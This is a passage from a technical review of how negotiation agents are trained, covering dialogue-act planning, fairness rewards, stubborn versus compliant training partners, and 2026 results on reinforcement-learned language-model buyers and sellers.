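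The language model that speaks for the agent also affects how hard the agent bargains, even though its parameters are frozen, because Deng's strategies don't name a price and the model still sets the size of the offer. When Deng and colleagues replaced ChatGPT with Vicuna or LLaMA 2 as the buyer's language model, the buyer gained more but reached fewer deals. They suggest that ChatGPT compromises more readily.

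Other planners search for a strategy during the conversation and need no training. Wang and Zhang's system practices with simulated partners that have different personalities and ways of resisting. With GPT-4o mini, its deeper search reached a deal in 97.9% of test cases, with an average gain of 0.91. That is about 0.93 per deal, or $199 for the television when the buyer's target was about $192. The people in He He's experiment instead settled near the midpoint between the two targets. The sellers' willingness to give up nearly the whole gap could mean that the planner is good, or equally that the sellers concede too easily.

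*A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier search planner of this type and includes human ratings of haggling dialogues. The raters found that the shallower search negotiated more rationally and the deeper one was better at closing deals.

### Learned codes inside language models

Researchers have also returned to learned codes, though so far mostly for conversations other than bargaining. *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that learns codes from recorded emotional-support and persuasion dialogues by finding which codes best help a language model reconstruct each message. A planner is then trained to choose among blends of these codes. The language model stays frozen, but reinforcement learning also adjusts an adapter that translates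 a code into input for the model, so it can still affect the wording somewhat.

The planner learned from the recordings and never practised with a simulated partner. In the persuasion task, where the agent asks for a donation, the success rate was 79.5% with the reinforcement stage and 57% without it. In negotiation, this approach would remove the compliant training partner. But the agent could learn only from recorded situations, and it would learn little about what makes people leave if few of the recordings included walkaways.

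*Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (Li, Lang and colleagues, 2026) trained models that converse about images while playing a character or adapting to a particular user. The method learns 128 codes. Like Yarats and Lewis's method, it infers each code from the text that follows, but it uses only the next token (a word or part of a word). Reinforcement learning then changes only the choice of code, while the model that writes the text stays fixed.

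Averaged over all their tests, this scored 4% better than ordinary token-level reinforcement learning, with a language model as the judge. The responses were also more varied. But the agent chooses a new code for every token, so a 200-token reply still takes 200 decisions. The method cuts the options at each step from about 152,000 tokens to 128 codes, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps, and that reduction was half the advantage of Zhao's plans. Li and colleagues also say it is unclear what the codes mean, so a developer couldn't search them for one that stands for "repeat the demand", as one could with a list of dialogue acts.

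In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025), the codes cover whole messages. The method groups players' messages in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, by meaning and treats each group as a strategy to optimise. It then adds new strategies over several rounds, so the agent isn't limited to its initial set.

### Fixing the offer before the words

The simplest way to separate the two decisions is to make the agent state its offer in a form that a program can read. *AgreeMate* (2024) applies the 2018 design to language models by having the model choose an act, such as "counter-price" or "insist", before it writes. *FishBargain* (2025), a system for sellers on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu, goes further and doesn't let the language model set the price. One component picks the act, another draws a price at random from a range based on the buyer's latest offer and the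 seller's lowest acceptable price, and the language model writes a message around that price. If the range starts at the buyer's offer, the agent can't do what the bed seller did and ask for less than the buyer has just offered.

*TradeWar* (2026) simulates trade talks in which agents bargain over tariffs and shares. The agents carry a plan from turn to turn and write both a message and a structured proposal. Before an agent signs, a checker confirms that the terms are valid and fit the plan. It doesn't assess whether the deal is good, so it wouldn't stop a foolish concession or an unreasonable demand.

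Some designs get the plan from the language model, with no training. In one experiment in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents have to fill in a short form before each message, naming something they can concede with little loss and something to demand in return. The planning instructions in *PieArena* address stubbornness directly by telling the agent to change tactics if the last round didn't move the opponent. This can discourage repetition, but the agent may still use a new tactic to push the same demand.

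Not everyone separates planning from wording. Tabacof and Joglekar train the whole model, with a KL penalty of weight 0.04.

The partner's decisions can be separated from its wording in the same way. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a simulator first chooses the partner's action and price, and a language model then puts them into words, under instructions not to change the action or add information. A language model playing the seller on its own may give in because agreeing is the natural thing to write next. When the simulator makes the decision, the language model can't give in, and developers can adjust how firmly the partner bargains without changing how it talks.

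## Changing the reward or the training partner

Dialogue acts and learned plans protect an agent's language, but the agent is still trained to maximize its own points against a partner that gives in. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* changed the reward and the partner, separately and together, and tested the agents with people.

### A reward that counts the gap

The new reward comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed it in 1999 because people in negotiations don't behave as if they cared only about their own winnings. If the agent scores x_i points and its partner x_j, the agent's reward is

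$$U_i = x_i - a\,\max(0,\,x_j-x_i) - b\,\max(0,\,x_i-x_j)$$

The agent loses a for each point by which it trails its partner, and b for each point by which it leads. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that b is no larger than a, so players mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also kept b below 1, because otherwise a player in the lead would lose nothing by throwing points away.

With both coefficients at zero, the reward is the selfish one of 2017. The researchers set both to 0.75 for the "fair" agents. In the earlier conversation where the simulated partner accepted nothing of value, the fair reward for the 8 to 0 split would have been 8 − 0.75 × 8 = 2. For an 8 to 7 split, which neither side proposed, it would have been 8 − 0.75 × 1 = 7.25. The selfish reward is 8 for both splits.

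At these settings, an agent that is ahead gains 0.25 from another point of its own and 0.75 from another point for its partner. An agent that is behind loses 0.75 whenever its partner gains a point. A split of 4 to 4 is worth 4 and a split of 6 to 10 is worth only 3, so the agent should choose the first, although both sides get more points from the second. A split of 4 to 10 is worth −0.5, less than no deal, so this reward sometimes gives an agent a reason to refuse, which the selfish reward never does.

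The training program can calculate this reward because it has both players' values for the items. The agent still has to work out from the conversation which deals would be fair.

### Two rewards and three partners

The researchers first trained two agents against a frozen imitation model, one with the selfish reward and one with the fair reward. The selfish agent is the standard one, trained much as in 2017. They then froze these two agents and used them as partners to train four more, which covered every combination of the two rewards and three partners. Every agent practised in nearly 16,000 conversations, about four times as many as in 2017. A conversation that reached 20 messages ended with zero points for both sides.

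People on the research site Prolific then bargained with the agents, once each. They earned a fixed fee plus a chance to win $10, and their odds depended on their performance and effort. They could walk away after the first turn, whereas the 2017 workers had to wait ten turns. The points below count failed negotiations as zero.

| Agent's reward | Training partner | People's points | Agent's points | Joint points | No deal |
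|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 4.70 | 5.58 | 10.28 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 9.79 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 6.18 | 5.90 | 12.09 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.72 | 5.99 | 11.71 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 5.87 | 6.04 | 11.91 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.59 | 5.80 | 11.39 | 5.2% |

The six agents' own scores did not differ significantly, so a developer who cares only about the agent's score couldn't choose between them on this evidence, although the paper calls the selfish agent trained with a selfish partner superior to the others. People scored higher with the fair agents, averaging 5.73 points compared with 5.16 with the selfish ones, a gap that chance alone would produce about 3% of the time. The training partner affected how often the selfish agents failed to reach a deal but made no detectable difference to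 the fair ones.

Training the selfish agent with a selfish partner instead of the imitation model cut its failures from 19 in 96 conversations to 10 in 103. This difference is about two standard errors, which is barely statistically significant, and it is one of several comparisons in the experiment. The evidence is stronger for the rise in people's points from 4.70 to 6.18, a difference of over three standard errors.

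Fewer failures explain less than half of that rise. If the standard agent had closed as many deals as the new one, but on its old terms, people would have averaged about 5.3 points. The rest came from better terms for people, who earned 6.85 points per deal with the new agent and 5.86 with the standard one. The new agent earned slightly less per deal, 6.54 against 6.96, but made up for it by closing more deals.

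People were also more satisfied with their negotiations with the fair agents and liked those agents more. Among the selfish agents, they preferred the one that had trained against a selfish partner.

### Why a stubborn partner teaches concession

When the new agent and its selfish partner both refused to compromise, they tended to deadlock and score zero, so training discouraged the agent's demands. The agent could earn 6 points instead by giving something up and reaching a deal.

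In the earlier example with a limit of ten demands, insisting on 9 points beats a sure 6 only if the partner yields to more than about 10% of demands. A partner that yields less often makes compromise the better choice, but it must still accept a good offer. If it refused everything, every conversation would score zero and the agent could not learn to do better.

An agent doesn't learn this lesson from a fair partner that agrees too easily. The fair agents reached a deal with people about 95% of the time, in conversations of only four or five messages. In one example, a fair agent and a person divide three books, a hat and two balls. To the agent, the books and the hat are worth 2 each and the balls 1 each. To the person, the hat is worth 8, the balls 1 each and the books nothing. The person asks for the hat and two books, and the agent replies "deal", so the agent scores 4 and the person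 scores 8.

The agent could have had all the books as well as the balls without taking any points from the person. Both would then have scored 8 points, and the agent's reward would have been 8 instead of 1. The fair reward gave the agent a good reason to ask for more, but it had also trained against a fair partner, so it may seldom have needed to ask.

The selfish agent that trained against a fair partner failed in 24.4% of its conversations with people, compared with 19.8% for the standard agent. The fair partner didn't help, but it may not have done harm, since chance could easily explain the difference. In one conversation, this agent values a book at 8 points and a hat at 2. The person offers it the book and asks for the hat and the four balls. Accepting would earn the agent 8 points, but it asks for both the book and the hat three times in all, before and after this offer, and the person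 walks away, leaving it with nothing.

The agent trained with the selfish partner still bargained hard. In another conversation, a person offers it four hats and a ball, worth 9 of its 10 points. It replies that it can't do that and needs the hats and at least one ball, which the person has just offered. The person agrees again.

The paper suggests that this agent also learned to find creative deals that help both sides. In the paper's example, the agent gives up a book worth 2 points to it and 10 to the person, and takes the ball and two of the three hats for 7 points. That is a sensible concession, but the agent left the third hat, which was worth a point to it and nothing to the person. Across all completed deals, the pair's joint score was 13.39 with this agent and 12.82 with the standard one. The difference is little more than one standard error, so the evidence that the agent finds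 better trades is weaker than the evidence that it makes concessions.

### When the partner learns to give in

An earlier experiment found less benefit from a selfish partner. In *Prosocial or Selfish?*, Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) had pairs of agents exchange proposals, without language, about which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each agent wanted some clauses and objected to others. A selfish agent's reward was its own score, which could be at most 1. A prosocial agent received its score only if the deal was Pareto-optimal and both sides gained, and otherwise lost half a point. Both kinds of agent lost half a point if they failed to agree.

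Each of 38 people played three games against each agent:

| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agreement with people | Agent's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 73.8% | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Selfish | Prosocial | 72.3% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Prosocial | Selfish | 92.9% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Prosocial | Prosocial | 87.4% | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Changing the selfish agent's partner made almost no difference to how often people agreed with it. One likely reason is that both agents were learning at the same time. When Sunder and colleagues trained two selfish agents together, one ended up compromising and the other scored more. They kept the higher scorer for their tests between agents. If they also used it with people, they were testing an agent whose partner had learned to give in. A frozen partner can't learn to give in, so the learning agent has to make the concessions.

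The people also had different incentives. Sunder and colleagues rewarded them for each game in which they outscored the agent, so they had little reason to accept the smaller share of a deal. This may have lowered the rate of agreement with the selfish agents, however those agents were trained.

### Asking an expert what to do

A partner that learned from recordings may not know how to answer a move that people rarely made in them. Kwon and colleagues tried to correct the partner as the agent found such moves. Their method, targeted data acquisition, repeats four steps:

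1. The agent negotiates with the partner and learns by reinforcement, as usual.
2. A program ranks the negotiations by how much the agent's moves surprised the partner.
3. In each of the 500 most surprising ones, an expert takes the partner's place and finishes the negotiation with the agent.
4. The partner learns to imitate the expert's answers along with the older data, and the agent resumes training against it.

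The ranking uses the least likely move in each negotiation:

$$s_n=\min_{x_t\in X^A}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{0:t-1},c_A)$$

Here X^A contains the agent's moves in negotiation n, c_A contains the agent's item counts and values, and p_θ is the probability the partner model assigns to each move. A negotiation with a 1-in-1,000 move therefore ranks ahead of one whose least likely move had a probability of 1 in 20. If the agent has started to badger its partner, the expert can disagree or end the conversation, and the partner learns to do the same.

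The expert in the experiment was a program that Kwon and colleagues trained by imitation on the full collection of human dialogues, while the partner started from the repetitive dialogues described earlier. The results therefore show what a poorly trained partner can learn from a better-trained one, but not how much a human expert would add.

In simulation, the agent made more Pareto-optimal deals than one trained with plain reinforcement learning, and gained a larger points lead than one whose training included imitation updates. But the two sides reached the highest possible joint score in 4% of its negotiations, compared with 6% for the agent trained with imitation updates and 3% for the one trained with plain reinforcement learning.

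The human test, in which 101 people each bargained with every agent, showed the same pattern. People rated the expert-guided agent and the one with imitation updates as the fairest and most effective, although agents trained with plain reinforcement learning scored better relative to their human partners. They also rated the expert-guided agent the biggest pushover. Even the expert scored less than the people it bargained with, which suggests that real negotiators push harder than those in the recordings.

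Kwon and colleagues estimate that each annotation would take a person less than a minute, so 50 people could provide 500 in about ten minutes. At the $9.50 an hour they paid their test participants, a round would cost about $80. The estimate is for dialogue acts, and answering in full sentences would presumably take longer.

Choosing the most surprising negotiations helped when the partner's original data was poor, but choosing at random worked better when Kwon and colleagues started from more varied dialogues. They also tried to do without the expert by adding a bonus point to the reward for every Pareto-optimal deal. Agreement rose, but the share of Pareto-optimal deals fell. They suspect that an all-or-nothing bonus gave the agent too little guidance.

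### What each remedy needs to know

A fairness reward requires the partner's score after every training game. This score is easy to calculate in a simulation, where the designer sets both players' values, but nobody can determine a real customer's values from a recorded sale. The Fehr–Schmidt formula also subtracts one side's points from the other's, so both need a common scale. The books-and-hats game has one because the whole pile is worth 10 to each player, but a landlord and a tenant do not.

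Knowing the partner's values during a negotiation may not be enough either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, language models given their partner's preferences described them accurately but didn't reliably get better deals for themselves. They made concessions the partner valued without consistently asking for something valuable in return.

Training against a stubborn partner doesn't require scoring the partner, but the partner has to refuse realistically. A 20-message limit is a crude substitute for a person who leaves after the second bad offer. An agent trained with that limit learns to concede before the messages run out, but a real person may have left by then.

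Researchers who train language models to negotiate now face the same choice. Tabacof and Joglekar trained their sellers against two buyers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and tested them against other buyers. They told every buyer that any deal above its reservation value beats no deal. A buyer that follows this instruction won't turn down a profitable deal for being unfair, as many people do in the ultimatum game. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) recommends training against many models, or against earlier versions of the agent, to find out whether an agent has learned to bargain or only to exploit one opponent.

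The same paper shows the opposite failure. Its reward was zero both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a deal worse than none, and reinforcement learning made the model less selective than it had been after imitation. The reward therefore needs to distinguish a bad deal from a justified refusal, or training meant to reduce stubbornness may teach the agent to accept anything.

An expert training partner could judge which deals to refuse, and refuse them. But the expert has to understand each new kind of negotiation and respond as the agent's future partners would.

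### Taking advantage of a fair agent

A fair agent may do well with people but lose to a selfish program. In the simulations for *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, the standard agent and the selfish agent trained against a fair partner both tended to exploit the agents with a fair reward. The selfish agent trained against a selfish partner scored consistently well, and so did its partners.

In Sunder and colleagues' experiments, the selfish agent trained with a selfish partner scored 0.75 against the prosocial agent trained with a prosocial partner, which scored 0.44. The other selfish agent scored 0.42 against the same selfish opponent, and the two reached agreement only 59% of the time. The prosocial agent trained with a selfish partner scored 0.50 against that opponent, the best result of the three. The exploited agent therefore scored no worse than the selfish agent that fought back, though it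 left the opponent with many more points.

Two prosocial agents that trained together averaged about 0.65 each. A developer who expects to meet such agents could earn more than that by sending a selfish one, and would then have no reason to switch to a prosocial one.

In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, Shea and Yu (2024) tried to design a reward that protects their agent from accepting too little. The agent sells a used car. The seller can accept no less than $12,500, and the buyer can pay no more than $13,500. The reward is the smaller of the two sides' gains, but it turns negative if the seller gets less than its fair share. The reward is therefore highest at $13,000, and a price slightly above that earns more than one slightly below. In 30 conversations with people, the agent's average price was $13,032.

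Shea and Yu also tested it against GPT-4-turbo buyers that insisted on keeping between 50% and 80% of the gains. The median result was an even split no matter how greedy the buyer was. But these buyers raised their limit every turn. Even one that insisted on 80% gave up a fifth of the remaining range each time, so none was a hard bargainer in the sense used here.

The agent has an obvious weakness against a buyer who waits. Once the two sides have made a total of 16 offers, it drops its price to $12,600 and stays there, so a buyer who refused every earlier price could take $900 of the $1,000 at stake. Shea and Yu acknowledge that someone could find a strategy that exploits their agent.

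Two fair agents can also fail to agree because they have different ideas of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two players must settle on the same option or get nothing. One option gives them 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. If one agent insists on the first because it has the higher total, and the other insists on the second because it is better for the worse-off player, neither gets anything.

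Stastny and colleagues found that agents cooperate more if they can follow more than one principle of fairness, although their methods assume that each agent knows the other's rewards. This flexibility can't remove the risk of exploitation, because the more willing an agent is to accept other principles, the more its partner can gain by insisting on the one that favors the partner most.

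## Language models trained to haggle over a price

A large language model can haggle in fluent English without any training in negotiation, but as a buyer it tends to give too much away. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that such models often accept bad offers within a few turns, reveal their budgets or exceed them. The model they started with, a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, usually opened with an offer close to its budget. In one negotiation, it had $56 to spend on a $70 cologne. It offered $50, then revealed its budget and paid the full $56.

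Reinforcement learning can make these models bargain harder, so it could also bring back the problems seen in 2017. Four papers from 2026 give some evidence on this. Three are about models trained to haggle over a single price, and the fourth uses contracts with several terms.

### Rewards that a program can check

All four papers use what researchers now call verifiable rewards. A program calculates the score from the recorded outcome, so nobody has to judge the conversation. The 2017 reward already worked this way. Offers can be hard to tell from remarks in free conversation, so the models make their offers in a fixed format that the program can read.

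For a deal at price P, the buyer in the experiment by Liu and colleagues earns

$$R=\frac{B-P}{|B-C|}$$

where B is the buyer's budget and C is the seller's cost, which the buyer can't see. The cologne cost its seller $23.24, so a price of $30 earns the buyer about 0.79 and a price of $56 earns nothing. Failing to agree also earns nothing. If the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, no price suits both sides and any deal earns a negative reward. A buyer that offers more than its budget gets −1, and the negotiation ends.

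Three of the papers turn rewards into updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and the fourth uses a close relative. Each attempt at the same purchase gets a score called an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and r̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The advantage replaces r − μ in the 2017 update. Because μ was an average over all scenarios, an ordinary deal in an easy scenario could look like a success. GRPO compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same purchase.

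Suppose a buyer makes eight attempts. In six it settles for a reward of 0.4, and in two it makes an extreme demand, which earns 0.9 once and fails once. The advantages are about −0.06 for each ordinary deal, +2.2 for the successful demand and −1.8 for the failed one. The two demands average 0.45, more than an ordinary deal earns, so training favours them. If two out of three such demands failed, they would average 0.3 and training would discourage them. If all eight attempts failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that purchase.

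GRPO therefore rewards stubbornness under the same conditions as the 2017 method did. It could also degrade the model's language, and Liu and colleagues set the KL penalty, the usual safeguard against this, to zero.

### Greed, deadlock and recovery

The buyer trained against a second copy of Qwen3, which played the seller and didn't learn. The buyer could send up to six messages, the seller could answer each one, and either side could quit. If the seller broke its cost limit, the program intercepted the reply, so the buyer couldn't learn to profit from such mistakes.

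Training took 60 updates of 512 negotiations each, and Liu and colleagues divide it into four phases.

| Updates | Buyer's opening offers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Fall sharply from close to the budget | Not yet in deadlock |
| 12–20 | Reach a low point | Lowest rate of the whole run |
| 20–30 | Rise slightly and level off | Recovers steadily |
| 30–60 | Fall again | Stays at about 90% |

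The second phase resembles the 2017 failure, with extreme demands and many lost deals. Liu and colleagues write that the seller "consistently walks away". But walking away shortens a conversation, and these conversations were unusually long, so many negotiations probably ran out of turns instead. The buyer earned nothing in either case. A few very good deals made up for the failures, and the buyer's average reward stopped rising.

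The buyer then moderated its demands, as we would expect if stubbornness lasts only while it is rewarded. The limit on turns also kept the buyer from gaining by insisting indefinitely. Liu and colleagues didn't train a second buyer against a seller that couldn't leave, so the experiment doesn't show how much the seller's freedom to quit contributed.

They tested the finished buyer on 128 products kept out of training, four times each:

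| Buyer | Agreement rate | Share of surplus won per deal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before training | 73.4% | 24% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 after training | 92.0% | 84% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, no extra training | 91.8% | 44% | 0.40 |

Training more than tripled the buyer's share of the surplus, which is the gap between the buyer's budget and the seller's cost. It also raised the agreement rate, partly because the trained model followed the rules more often. The untrained model offered more than its budget in 10% of negotiations, which ended them at once, and the trained model almost never did.

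### Persuasion or a soft seller?

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to "advanced persuasion". In their example, the trained buyer opens at $10 for the $70 cologne and says its budget is tight. The seller replies that it can't go below $30. The buyer offers $25, and the seller asks for $35. The buyer then says $30 is its best offer, although it could pay $56, and the seller accepts.

The buyer tripled its opening offer in three messages, so it wasn't a hard bargainer in the sense used here. But the seller had already come down from $70 to $30 after a single low offer and a brief excuse. The buyer may have learned how far this seller drops its price after a low offer, and the wording may have mattered little. Liu and colleagues don't report testing this by sending the same offers with neutral wording.

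The trained buyer also negotiated with GPT-5.4, a seller it hadn't met in training. It reached agreement in 75.0% of negotiations, up from 60.5% for the untrained model, and its average reward was 0.41. When GPT-5.4 played the buyer against the same seller, it reached agreement 91.4% of the time, but its average reward was only 0.18. The trained buyer therefore failed to reach agreement almost three times as often as GPT-5.4 did, but still earned more than twice as much on average.

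The paper lists 0.41 as both the trained buyer's reward against GPT-5.4 and its surplus per completed deal. The surplus figure can't cover only completed deals, because a quarter of the negotiations failed and earned nothing. Dividing the rewards by the agreement rates gives about 0.54 per completed deal for the trained buyer and 0.20 for GPT-5.4.

Liu and colleagues don't measure whether training harmed the language. The one conversation they print is in readable English, but we can't tell from it whether the buyer uses the same few sentences with every seller.

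### When another buyer is waiting

Three months later, much the same group published *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which Qwen3 plays a seller with one item and three possible buyers. The buyers can't see each other's conversations. The seller can send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it has to choose how to divide them among the buyers. A buyer's offers stay open until that buyer quits or has received three messages.

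This changes the cost of losing a deal. The earlier formula for insisting on v points used the chances that the partner yields (c) or leaves (w) each turn. If the agent can turn to someone else when the partner leaves, and expects to earn F there, insisting is worth

$$V=\frac{c\,v+w\,F}{c+w}$$

In the earlier example, insisting on 9 points earned 5.4 on average, less than a sure 6. A fallback worth 4 points raises that average to 7.0 and makes insisting the better choice. The other buyers raise the seller's reservation value, so refusing a poor offer can be good bargaining even if the buyer leaves. The formula ignores the experiment's limit on messages. Each message to one buyer leaves fewer for the others, which lowers F.

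The buyers were frozen copies of the trained buyer from the first paper, and they could quit the negotiation. The program made them all open at 25% to 30% of the list price to hide their budgets. The seller's reward was its profit divided by the profit it would have made at the list price. It received 0 for no sale and −1 for offering a price below cost or breaking another rule. Training again used no KL penalty.

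This time training had no deadlock phase. In the first 12 updates, the seller learned not to sell below cost. It then learned to close more deals, but it started to win much higher prices and find the buyer with the largest budget only after about 30 updates. Training may have gone more smoothly because other buyers remained, so a hard demand rarely ended the seller's chances.

Liu and colleagues tested the seller in its familiar market and in a less familiar one. The less familiar market had five buyers taken from three stages of the earlier training, freely chosen opening offers, and a limit of nine messages.

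| Market | Seller | Sold the item | Share of surplus per sale | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three buyers | Untrained | 35.5% | 5% | −0.15 |
| Three buyers | Trained | 82.8% | 70% | 0.58 |
| Five buyers | Untrained | 73.7% | 19% | 0.06 |
| Five buyers | Trained | 70.7% | 77% | 0.54 |
| Five buyers | GPT-5.1 with reasoning | 95.1% | 42% | 0.40 |

With five buyers, the trained seller won far more per sale than the untrained one and sold about as often. Its sale rate was 3 points lower, which is less than one standard error if this test also had 256 negotiations, as the first did. The comparison with GPT-5.1 looks more like the 2017 pattern. The trained seller failed to sell in 29% of negotiations and GPT-5.1 in only 5%, although the trained seller still earned more overall.

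That ranking is based on unsold items costing the seller nothing. If each unsold item cost the seller more than about 57% of the possible profit at the list price, GPT-5.1's milder approach would earn more. A seller who must clear a warehouse might therefore prefer the untrained model, while one who can easily relist the item wouldn't.

These rates also don't show how many buyers walked out, and neither do the paper's other measures. One sale counts as a success whatever happened in the other conversations. With three buyers, the trained seller wrote to 2.47 of them on average, but at most one of those conversations could have ended in a sale.

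The printed negotiation resembles the old stubbornness more than the cologne sale did. The trained seller asks each of three buyers for a stroller organiser's list price of $34.99. It tells one buyer, "I cannot accept less than list price," but accepts $32.50 after that buyer's earlier offers of $10.45 and $18.00. No buyer would see that the seller was making the same demand of the others. The untrained seller sells the same product for $19, 25 cents above cost, without contacting the other two buyers.

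### When the reward ignores bad deals

Reinforcement had almost the opposite effect in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters first learned to imitate selected negotiations between language models, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but lowered their agreement rate. Reinforcement against a fixed partner, a leading commercial or open model of the time, then restored agreement, but the models gave up some of the surplus.

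The paper attributes the problem to the training reward, which was zero for both a sensible refusal and an irrational deal. Under the rules of the game, a buyer that makes an irrational deal by paying more than its limit gets a utility of minus infinity, but the training reward didn't include that penalty.

GRPO helps explain why the omission matters. In about a third of the scenarios, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so no price suited both. If every attempt at such a scenario earns zero, whether the model walks away or overpays, every advantage is zero and the update makes neither choice more likely. In the other scenarios, a profitable deal earns more than walking away. Training therefore strengthens the habit of accepting, without any counteracting updates from the scenarios where no price suits both.

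Penalising bad deals taught the first buyer trained by Liu and colleagues to quit negotiations where the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget. Its average reward in those negotiations rose from −0.44 towards zero as it learned. A lower agreement rate is an improvement in such cases, so researchers should report them separately from negotiations where a worthwhile deal exists.

The bilateral-trade paper also compared five models without this extra training in 15,000 negotiations, and its results suggest that a firm negotiator need not lose deals. One model opened far from its limit and then conceded gradually. It won the largest share of the surplus and reached agreement most often. The buyer that conceded most readily did worst on both measures. With only five models, other differences might explain the ranking, but the result fits the cologne sale, where real concessions followed an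 extreme opening.

### Both failures in one small model

Tabacof and Joglekar compared model sizes by training four versions of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers. The sellers negotiated contracts with seven to ten terms, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for price haggling. Each deal scores between 0 and 1, and each failed negotiation counts as −0.3 in the overall score.

| Parameters | Agreement, before and after | Score per deal, before and after | Change in overall score |
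|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 93.9%, 90.9% | 0.469, 0.496 | +0.001 |
| 4.5 billion | 99.7%, 99.7% | 0.431, 0.455 | +0.023 |
| 12 billion | 100%, 99.8% | 0.525, 0.590 | +0.063 |
| 31 billion | 100%, 100% | 0.542, 0.620 | +0.078 |

All the models won better terms, but the smallest lost enough deals to cancel out the gain, while the larger ones kept nearly all of theirs. Size may not be the cause, because the two smaller models have a different architecture and each model was trained only once. When Tabacof and Joglekar tripled the learning rate, the smallest model's agreement rate rose to 94.8% and its overall score improved by 0.037.

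Trained at ten times the original rate, the smallest model became more stubborn and less readable. Its score per deal rose to 0.582, but its agreement rate fell to 87.6%. In the failed negotiations, it kept making counter-offers without conceding. After training, more than half of its messages began with "I appreciate", up from 16%, and 92% contained stray fragments of the code it used to record its offers. It also sent buyers unfilled placeholders such as "[mention your specialty]".

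This happened despite a KL penalty. The 31-billion-parameter model with the tripled rate drifted further from its starting point than the smaller model, with a KL divergence of 0.44 against 0.31, but it passed all four checks the researchers had set in advance. The total drift therefore didn't show which model had gone wrong. The larger model also repeated itself somewhat, beginning 30% of its messages with the same three words.

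The small model had also learned to exploit its training partners, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Its overall score across the two test buyers rose by 0.05, but the published averages imply that it gained about 0.11 against GPT-5.6-Terra, a later model from the same company as the training partners, and lost about 0.01 against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Because the test included only one model from each company, it can't show whether the difference comes from Terra's similarity to the training partners or from something particular to Terra.

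At the original learning rate, most of what the larger seller models gained came from the buyers, whose losses equalled 88% of the seller's gain for the 12-billion-parameter model and 93% for the largest. At the tripled rate, these figures fell to 55% and 48%, so about half of the gain came from better trades.

### Able to leave, but willing?

The four training set-ups differ in whether the partner could end the negotiation.

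| Learning agent | Training partner | Could the partner quit? | Agreement after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer facing one seller | Frozen, untrained Qwen3 | Yes | Higher |
| Seller facing several buyers | Frozen, trained Qwen3 buyers | Yes | Higher with familiar buyers, about the same with five unfamiliar ones |
| Models that first imitated negotiations | Fixed leading model | Yes | Higher than after imitation |
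| Sellers of contracts with several terms | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini | No | Lower for the smallest model, almost unchanged for the others |

The results fit the view that a partner who can leave restrains an agent's demands, but they don't prove it, because the tasks, rewards and models differ as well. A partner that can quit may also still accept a bad offer. Liu and colleagues told their seller to accept only prices above its cost and to quit if a deal seemed out of reach. They didn't tell it to leave over a poor price.

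The trained buyer left the seller only 16% of the surplus per deal, and the seller still agreed 92% of the time. By comparison, people in the ultimatum game refused a third of the offers that gave them 20% of the money. Real sellers can't see the buyer's budget, so they might refuse less often than people in the ultimatum game did. But they also might not come down from $70 to $30 after one low offer.

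All four papers tested their agents against other language models. Liu and colleagues came closest to testing with difficult people by instructing some sellers to behave badly. The trained buyer reached agreement with 77% of sellers that begged and 73% of those that insulted it. With sellers told to refuse almost every offer, it reached agreement only 40% of the time and earned an average of 0.12. With the same sellers, the untrained model reached agreement in fewer than 1% of negotiations and exceeded its budget in 37%.

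## Language models trained to divide several goods

When a model negotiates over several goods, it can gain by pushing harder or by trading away goods its partner values more. A higher score may therefore come from tougher demands, better trades or fewer failed negotiations.

### Three versions of Deal or No Deal

In 2024, Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on the books-and-hats game and varied how much each player cared about the other's points. If a player scores X and its partner Y, the player's reward is

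$$R = X+\lambda Y$$

When λ is 0, the game is the original one, which mixes shared and opposed interests. When λ is 1, both players earn the total, so they have no reason to compete. When λ is −1, each player wants to beat the other by as much as possible.

Their training method is called filtered behaviour cloning. The model plays a copy of itself, learns to imitate the above-average dialogues, and repeats the process. Each game produces two dialogues, one from each player's side, which are filtered separately.

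If the average score is 5 and a game ends 8 to 4, training uses only the winner's side. In the original version, a failed game scores zero, so the model never imitates it, but training doesn't make the words in it less likely either. Suppose the model makes hard demands in half its games, which earn 9 or nothing equally often, and compromises in the other half, which earn 4 or 7 equally often. Compromises average 5.5 points and hard demands 4.5, but the overall average is 5, so the filter keeps half of each and training favours neither.

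The table shows results before and after training. Failed games count as zero.

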